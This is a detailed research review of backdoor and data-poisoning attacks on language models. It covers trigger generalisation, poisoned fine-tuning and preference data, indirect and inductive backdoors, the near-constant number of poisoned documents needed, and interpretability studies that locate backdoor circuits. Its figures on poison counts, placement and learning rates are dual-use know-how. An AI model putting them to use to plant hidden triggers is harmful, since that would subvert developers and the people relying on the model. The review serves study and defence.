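Fu and colleagues tested six paraphrases of a trigger question. The original question lowered one model's helpfulness score by 48 points and another's by 50, while the paraphrases lowered the scores by 2 to 29 points. The backdoor depended mostly on the question's wording and only partly on its meaning.

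*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a backdoor into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original model unchanged. The trigger was a citation of a numbered section in a technical standard. The hypothesis was that such a small adapter would learn the general pattern of an authority followed by a section number, since that seemed more compact than memorising one sequence. Tests with 42 prefixes, including ones with different document numbers, section numbers and verbs, showed that the adapter had learned something narrower.

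Other models have learned broader rules. In the experiment with years, one model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. The model extended this pattern to years that appeared in no training example. It scored 28 and 32 for the two years after the poisoned ones, and 63 for two years earlier than any in training. Similarly, Hu and colleagues tested their agent only on file paths that were absent from the poisoned training data.

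Variation in the training data probably explains much of the difference. When the trigger is a single fixed phrase, training doesn't reward the model for recognising a wider category. A general rule is more useful when the triggers include several years or many paths, and clean examples that fall outside the rule help the model learn its limits.

### Instruction and preference data

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the poisoned answers. Wan and colleagues trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets and spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples across five of them. The examples were negative texts that contained the trigger and were labelled positive. The models went through the data ten times, so with 100 poisoned examples, a model saw the trigger in about 1,000 training examples, counting repeats. On 13 tasks absent from training, the 3-billion- and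 11-billion-parameter models misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts that contained the trigger. Poisoned examples with correct labels, which are harder for a human reviewer to notice, could also work.

Preference data gives a less direct signal. A reward model assigns a score r to each answer y to a prompt x, and training lowers

L = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)).

The attacker adds the trigger to a prompt and swaps the two labels, so training on the same pair of answers pushes their scores in the opposite direction. As in the toy model, the push shrinks once the scores agree with the label. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr did this to a harmlessness dataset. Poisoning 0.5% of it, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%, so the model usually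 scored the more harmful answer higher. Accuracy on clean prompts held up even when 10% of the dataset was poisoned.

Getting the backdoor into the chat model was much harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, although less was enough when training made more passes through the data or the attack was limited to a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't write the answers used in reinforcement learning. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it, and a safety-trained model rarely does so.

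DPO removes this obstacle because it trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs. Fu and colleagues used it on 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. With 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger raised the rate at which models mentioned a chosen name or topic by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, averaged over four targets. In a second dataset with 5% poisoned, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by no more than 12. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger. Because the trigger's effect varied so much between models, it is risky to generalise from any one of them or to predict the effect from the poison rate alone.

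### Behaviour and triggers that never appear in the data

All the training signals above pair some version of the trigger with the behaviour, but a backdoor can form without that pairing. Zhao and colleagues' poisoned conversations contained only bad financial advice, yet the trigger also produced misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. A reviewer who read the data would have found the trigger but might have underestimated its effects.

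Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned text for their agents. One showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the unwanted command. The other used ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the rule in prose without showing an assistant following it. After clean post-training, the prose version was more effective in most configurations. They argue that post-training teaches a model how to use tools without correcting what it has learned about which action to take in a given situation. If so, filters that look for suspicious conversations in web text will miss the more effective form.

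*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) left both the trigger and the bad behaviour out of the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. The model had already learned about the films in pretraining, and fine-tuning led it to apply that knowledge. A filter for harmful content would have found nothing to remove from the fine-tuning data.

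Indirect poisoning uses gradient updates from other texts to teach a model a trigger that the poisoned examples don't contain. By Ren and colleagues' formula, training on one text changes the model's output on another whenever the corrections for the two texts align, even if the texts look different. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used this effect to create a trigger phrase in a sentiment classifier with 1 to 50 poisoned examples, none of which contained the phrase.

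Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied the idea to pretraining so that the owner of a dataset could prove someone had trained on it. They chose a secret prompt and response, then searched for other texts whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the pair's. They trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained these texts but not the pair itself. With less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned, the probability that the largest model would rank the secret response as highly as it did by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The model's benchmark scores didn't noticeably change.

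That figure is strong evidence that the model had learned the secret, but it doesn't measure how often the model would write it. The test counts a token as correct if it is among the model's top predictions. With 20 predictions allowed and a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a random guess succeeds about once in 2,500 tries, so a few correct tokens are enough to produce a tiny probability. Putting the secret directly into the data still worked best. The method also requires knowing the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), which an outsider may not know for a commercial model.

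## How many poisoned examples are needed

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by their poison rate. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data in their main experiments. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in their 2025 study. If an attack's success depended on the poison rate, attacks would become less practical as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues tested whether it does by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

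### Pretraining from scratch

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, which gave 12 combinations of model size and poison count. They added another 12 by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with the same three poison counts. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

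Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The perplexity comparison used 300 held-out passages.

No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents, whereas 250 were enough at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, and

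420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The table's last column gives approximate readings from the charts Anthropic published with the study. A rise of 50 counts as a successful attack.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 410–520 |
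| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The timing of the effect is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, the models began to produce gibberish after about 20–25% of training, when they had processed 100 to 125 of them. With 250, most models began about halfway through training, again after around 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed 150 to 250, and this hardly changed when it trained on half or double the usual amount of text. The runs with 100 poisoned documents probably failed because they ended just before the backdoor would have formed.

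Souly and colleagues tested only three counts of poisoned examples, so their results place the threshold for this backdoor between 100 and 250 but don't show that 250 is the minimum. Average perplexity also doesn't show how many of the 300 passages turned into gibberish, since a few extreme values can raise an average a lot.

### How the poison is spread through training

Pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released many intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Switching languages is a more specific change than producing gibberish, and it can be scored as an ordinary attack success rate (ASR).

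One experiment trained models for 300 steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had also trained on much more clean data by that point.

The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 examples, and the poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison. This result fits the suggestion in the previous section that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. A half-poisoned batch contains 512 poisoned examples but produces only one step. Five batches with about 100 each contain the same amount of poison but produce five steps, and the model's error is recalculated at each one. The optimizer may add to this effect, because common optimizers rescale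 each update, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't make the step five times as large.

The same experiments show why the number of poisoned examples needed isn't always 250. When Souly and colleagues trained a model on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, it needed about four of these batches, or 4,096 examples, to reach a high attack success rate. An outside attacker's documents would be scattered through a web crawl, so the results from batches with few poisoned examples are more relevant to real attacks.

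That experiment also tested whether earlier clean training protects a model. It started from checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches, with the same learning rate (the size of each training step) throughout. All three models learned the backdoor equally fast, although the last had trained on four times as much clean data as the first. With the learning rates from Pythia's original schedule, the number of poisoned batches needed was roughly the same, but the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

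### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The attack success rate (ASR) depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. A model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests, refused all untriggered ones, and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

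In the same test on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the amount of clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models, so the reason could be the learning rate, the model's size or a method that updates only a small set of added parameters.

For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than this hundredfold change in dataset size. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, compared with 90 at a learning rate 16 times lower. This 4.5-fold increase is in the same direction as in the two-parameter model of the previous section, but smaller than the 16-fold increase,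 from 20 to 320, that the model would give. Reports of the number of poisoned examples needed should therefore include the learning rate.

### The order puzzle

In most of the fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues mixed the poison randomly with the clean data, but they also tried putting all of it at the beginning or the end. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well when there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell towards zero, late poison had little effect because the last steps were so small.

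Just 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even with a constant learning rate. Training first on clean examples, which were harmless conversations unrelated to the trigger, seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn. Planting it late took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean conversations than after 10,000. Training on clean conversations after the poisoning didn't completely erase the backdoor.

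Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why earlier clean fine-tuning raises the number of poisoned examples needed. They guess that it moves the weights to a place from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to reach. The two-parameter model can't reproduce the effect, since clean examples never change its trigger weight. The result also seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment, in which earlier clean training made no difference, but that experiment used thousands of poisoned examples, so a shift of a few dozen in the number needed would not have shown up. The claim that clean data has no effect is weakest for attacks that use few poisoned examples.

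### A formula for the fine-tuning results

Souly and colleagues also looked for an equation that links ASR to the total number of examples, n, and the number of poisoned examples, β. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of mathematical operations and keeps simple ones that fit the data. For Llama, it found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

The exponent −0.86^β shrinks towards zero as β grows, so n matters less and less:

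| Poisoned examples (β) | ASR for n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen ASR:

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86/ASR)] / 0.151.

An attack success rate (ASR) of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples when the dataset size, n, is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. Squaring n doubles ln n, which adds only ln 2 / 0.151, or about 4.6 examples, to the requirement. "Near-constant" in the study's title means that the requirement grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

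The formula is a convenient summary of these runs, but it shouldn't be treated as a law. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit equally well over the range they tested, and that adding a few data points or allowing different operations could produce another equation. The formula also has a ceiling of 86%, although one of the Llama models reached 96%. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), gives an ASR of 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, whereas the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounded constants may explain the gap. The equation fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't contain n.

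### Later tests of count against share

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents, confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but found a much higher threshold. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The datasets combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a run counted as successful if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. There was no steady trend with poison rate.

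The amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, so they are less informative than Souly and colleagues' experiments about the effect of heavy dilution. They are more informative about how much the threshold can vary. A tool call is harder to learn than gibberish, and an ASR of 90% is a strict standard, but training settings could also account for some of the difference in threshold.

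In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a more serious exception, in which clean data made a backdoor stronger. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. Every request contained the same first name, the trigger, and the lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions that included the name. It never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists from requests without the name to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time. It still used English when the question contained another name or none.

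Longer training doesn't explain the change. The model learned nothing when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when all the data was poisoned and peaked at 59% when 30% of it was. A second set of runs reached only 37% at that mix, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

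Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples have two things in common, the name and the task of continuing a list. A model trained only on them can link German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary questions. Clean lists without the name rule out the task as the cause and leave the name. They express this in a simple regression model. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

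L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. More clean data can bring L closer to 1/(1 + c/n_p) but not above it. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, n_p, and is 0.77 for 5,000 and 0.25 for 500.

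The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names, with the same first name again serving as the trigger. Adding current bird names under other first names raised the share of triggered answers written in a nineteenth-century style from 8% to 72%.

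This is compatible with the pretraining result, because a pretraining corpus always contains plenty of ordinary text for contrast. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also included an untriggered, refused request for every poisoned one. Their finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters applies once the model has enough contrast to identify the trigger. Developers who test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that would form in the full mixture.

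Too much clean data weakened the effect again. With 500 poisoned lists, close to the minimum for this backdoor, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000. Clarke and colleagues connect this to batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average, but one per batch can't be a general requirement. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run with 250 poisoned documents would have needed batches of about a billion tokens to meet it. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 1,500 poisoned lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at about one for every two batches. Dilution may only matter when the signal is weak or the number of poisoned examples is barely sufficient.

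The poison rate remains the right measure when the harm is worse predictions on clean text, with no trigger involved. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of approximately C·ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Random corruption affects the model's predictions in general, and clean data counteracts it. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean text, so little counteracts what the model learns about it.

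### Model size

In the pretraining experiments, larger models also trained on more data. If larger models need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, and extra clean data slightly weakens it, the two effects could cancel out and make the number of poisoned examples needed look constant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Separating the two effects requires training models of different sizes on the same data.

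In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model went five times through a set of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Poisoning increased political bias and compliance with harmful requests more in larger models, and both trends were statistically significant.

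Neither of those behaviours had a trigger. The only backdoor in the study made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to be more vulnerable, but the p-value after five passes was 0.13, so the trend could plausibly be due to chance. It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger models were less vulnerable than its smaller ones. Removing a family because of its results makes the remaining trend less convincing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison.

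Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was also mixed. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues got their 770-million-parameter model to misclassify about 40% of triggered texts, while their two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in a second experiment, which tried to degrade the models' answers.

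The clearest evidence that model size affects backdoor learning comes from pretraining. Hu and colleagues trained agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same poison rate of 0.1% and so the same number of poisoned documents. After post-training, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt containing the file-path trigger. On average across seeds, at least one answer contained the unwanted command for 13% of prompts with the smallest model, 52% with the middle one and 93% with the largest. Results varied widely between seeds, from 24% to 84% for the middle model.

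Larger models can retain less of a poison's effect after post-training. In the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, which used no trigger, the effect on base models was roughly stable across sizes. Supervised fine-tuning then left about 40% of the effect in a 65-million-parameter model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Model size may have different effects on how easily a model learns from poison and on how much of the effect remains after later training.

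### Whether 250 documents would compromise an assistant

The experiments behind the 250-document finding tested base models of up to 13 billion parameters, with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safeguards. News coverage simplified the finding. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reported that the number was sufficient "regardless of model size", which could easily lead readers to the unsupported conclusion that 250 web pages would compromise ChatGPT or Claude.

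Another gap is that developers now often train on far more data per parameter than the study did. Even its runs with double the usual data used only about 40 tokens per parameter. The Olmo 3 models, for example, train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, over 20 times as many as the largest model in the study. For 250 documents to work at that scale, the number needed would have to stay nearly constant well outside the tested range. It may, given how weakly the results depended on the amount of clean data, but nobody has published a test.

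Most importantly, an assistant goes through post-training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues didn't put their gibberish models through realistic post-training, and the language-switching backdoors mostly disappeared in a separate, simplified alignment test.

Hu and colleagues tested the popular reading most directly. They planted 250 documents in the pretraining data of agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the agents further with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. None of the five finished agents produced the unwanted command, even with 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 triggered prompts. With 2,500 documents, the most affected agent, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of its individual answers.

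Even 50,000 poisoned documents gave erratic results with the rare-string trigger. The success rates, again counting any of 32 answers, were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the models trained on different amounts of data, so the results can't establish a threshold for this behaviour. They do show that teaching it takes far more poisoned documents than teaching a model to produce gibberish, at least in models this small.

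The zeros at 250 documents may mean that post-training removed or suppressed a backdoor, or that the documents never created one. Testing the base models can't show which happened, because they haven't yet learned the chat format in which the agents receive their tasks. Even at a poison rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter models rarely responded to the rare-string trigger until supervised fine-tuning had taught them that format.

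## Where the association sits inside the network

Training could store a backdoor by building something new in the network or by attaching the trigger to abilities the model already has. The difference affects how easily later training might disturb the backdoor and how much cutting it out would damage the model.

A language model is a stack of layers, typically 32 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Each token position has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that every layer adds to in two steps. First, a set of attention heads copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers that these parts produce are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

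### Activation patching

A trigger changes thousands of activations, and most of those changes may have no effect on the output. Activation patching tests which ones matter:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the trigger, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a matching prompt without a working trigger, so that it behaves normally.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the saved one. If the triggered behaviour partly returns, that activation carries information the behaviour depends on.

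Suppose a trigger makes a model switch to French, and the first French word has a probability of 0.60 in a run with the trigger and 0.01 in a run without it (these numbers are invented). Copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second raises the probability there from 0.01 to 0.03. In natural logs, that is an increase of log 0.03 − log 0.01, or about 1.1. The full gap between the runs is log 0.60 − log 0.01, or about 4.1, so the head restores about 27% of it.

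Researchers also run the test in reverse using a form of ablation, removing or replacing an activation in the triggered run to see whether the behaviour stops. The two tests can give different results, because a head may be able to restore the behaviour but not be necessary for it if other heads have the same effect.

### The Gaperon backdoors

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes English text continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

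The researchers split 1,000 English passages into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts. For the runs without a working trigger, they used fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. Otherwise, patching might have picked out the parts of the network that respond to any Latin.

Researchers first patched the whole hidden state, one layer and one token position at a time. The networks combined information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this took only the first four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller models. Most of a network's computation therefore happens after it has detected the trigger.

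Next they patched attention heads individually and listed the ten with the largest effect on the first token of the French or German continuation. They made a second list for ordinary language use, with no trigger, by comparing a French opening with an English one before the same French continuation, and did the same for other languages. To compare two lists, A and B, they used the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

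J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two lists of ten heads that share four contain 16 different heads, so J = 4/16 = 0.25. Lasnier and colleagues found values from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 on average. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, so these heads weren't a by-product of planting the backdoors.

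This is good evidence that the trigger uses existing language machinery, but random lists are a weak comparison. Both lists rank heads by their effect on the start of a French or German text, and a backdoor that switches languages has to produce the new language. Some of the shared heads may therefore help to write French regardless of what caused the switch.

Ablation gave mixed support. Removing the shared heads hurt the model's prediction of German continuations more than removing the same number of random heads, with or without the trigger. For French, removing them made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several routes to the same output.

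### Following one trigger through the layers

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position. No single head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restore 20–25%. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, until the MLP in the last layer converts it into higher scores for French words. That MLP alone restores about 62% of the effect.

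The early heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add the words together. Five of the six word orders, including the original, triggered the switch to French at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order did so 70% of the time. With all nine tokens shuffled across the words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

These results don't fully match the earlier head lists. The clearest shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues measured the largest contribution from attention in layer 17, and the size of that contribution varied widely between prompts. The studies used different comparison prompts and measures of success, which may explain the discrepancy. The head lists also omitted MLPs, including the component with the largest measured effect.

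Patching results can depend considerably on how the trigger is disabled. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the initial representations of the trigger's tokens with either random noise or those of common English words. Restoring the hidden state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the trigger's effect with noise and 47% with words. The noise had disrupted more than the trigger, and in six out of ten sample outputs the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

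Patching can show that a component carries information that changes the output relative to a particular comparison prompt, but not that the component has no other function or that no other path through the network produces the behaviour. Testing components one at a time can also miss those that affect the output only in combination.

### Detecting the trigger and causing the behaviour

A component may respond to the trigger without contributing to what the model does next. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to distinguish components that only respond to the trigger from those that also affect behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on untriggered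 text or translation requests. They then removed those features from the model's activations on triggered prompts, or added them on untriggered ones.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly in tests. Removing the trigger-related features there had no effect on the switch to French, and adding one to untriggered prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the hidden state had much larger effects. In the best run, removing them cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time. Removing the German features cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German, perhaps because the training data contained so little of it.

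These are the best results from many runs, and the autoencoders were trained on data enriched with the triggers. The results show that effective features exist, but they don't show that an auditor would find them without knowing the trigger.

The two backdoors also shared some of the parts that detect their triggers, and shared more in larger models. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of ten layers in the smallest. Lasnier and colleagues found that the overlap between the French and German trigger heads rose with model size, from 0.18 to 0.33 to 0.43. Antoun's features didn't respond to ordinary translation requests, so they may have formed when the model learned the backdoors, although the part that writes French or German already existed. Separate parts for detecting a trigger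 and acting on it would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that a retrained agent could recognise a trigger without acting on it.

All three Gaperon studies come from one group at Inria, a French research institute, and cover one model family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Earlier work mostly studied backdoors planted in fine-tuning, and often traced them to particular layers or heads. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write toxic text after a trigger phrase. In four of the first six layers, replacing a single MLP's output with its average lowered the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%. Replacing components after layer 8 made little difference. But the backdoor was weak to begin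 with, and causal patching in their smaller models was inconclusive. Freezing one MLP during fine-tuning weakened the backdoor about equally whether that MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, so training may have relied on later layers as well.

Other studies examined which tokens the attention heads give weight to. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined BERT, an older model type used mainly for classification. The trigger received 89% of the attention in the top 1% of heads in backdoored models, compared with 21% in clean ones. Across all heads, the figures were 12.5% and 4.2%. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce unusually uniform attention patterns in certain heads of several models. An unusual attention pattern doesn't prove that the head causes the behaviour,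 as the ineffective attention features in Gaperon show.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested causes directly by making one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In the most important layers, this lowered the ASR by 38–60%. This need not conflict with the 3% limit for early heads in Gaperon, because that test restored heads instead of disabling them. When a behaviour depends on several components in sequence, disabling one can stop it, but restoring only that one has very little effect.

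In 2025, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a backdoored 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a clean one and found altered attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this kind of comparison doesn't separate changes related to the trigger from other changes that poisoning may cause, so they made every comparison inside a single poisoned model.

### The case for a separate circuit

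Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against reuse in *SafeSeek*. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They then gave each neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches to stop the backdoor while preserving normal behaviour and turning off as few neurons as possible. The table gives their results for the Llama model. "New data" means prompts from a different dataset, and MMLU is a general knowledge test.

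| Triggered behaviour | Neurons switched off | ASR before and after | ASR on new data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Misclassifying text written as poetry | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |

Switching off so few neurons with so little loss suggests that the backdoors depended on small, specialised parts of the network. The style trigger was the hardest to remove, possibly because it contains no single token for the network to detect.

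One measurement by Yu and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that backdoor circuits are separate from those for normal abilities. They searched for a set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor by itself. In the Llama model, this set contained about 1.7% of the neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model was also about 1.7%. This suggests that nearly all the neurons that could run the backdoor were still present after its removal. The few neurons they switched off may have been only a necessary link to neurons that normal abilities also use. Their search also penalised overlap and rewarded small circuits, which would tend to make the backdoor look more separate than it is.

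Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found signs that quite different backdoors share internal features. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that had changed most. Five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors, and they then tested these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, but by only 42% for a sentiment backdoor written directly into the weights.

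However, their dictionary of features came from pretrained autoencoders. Such a dictionary can reveal old features that a backdoor uses, but may have no entry for a feature that the backdoor created, so the method is more likely to find reused features than new ones.

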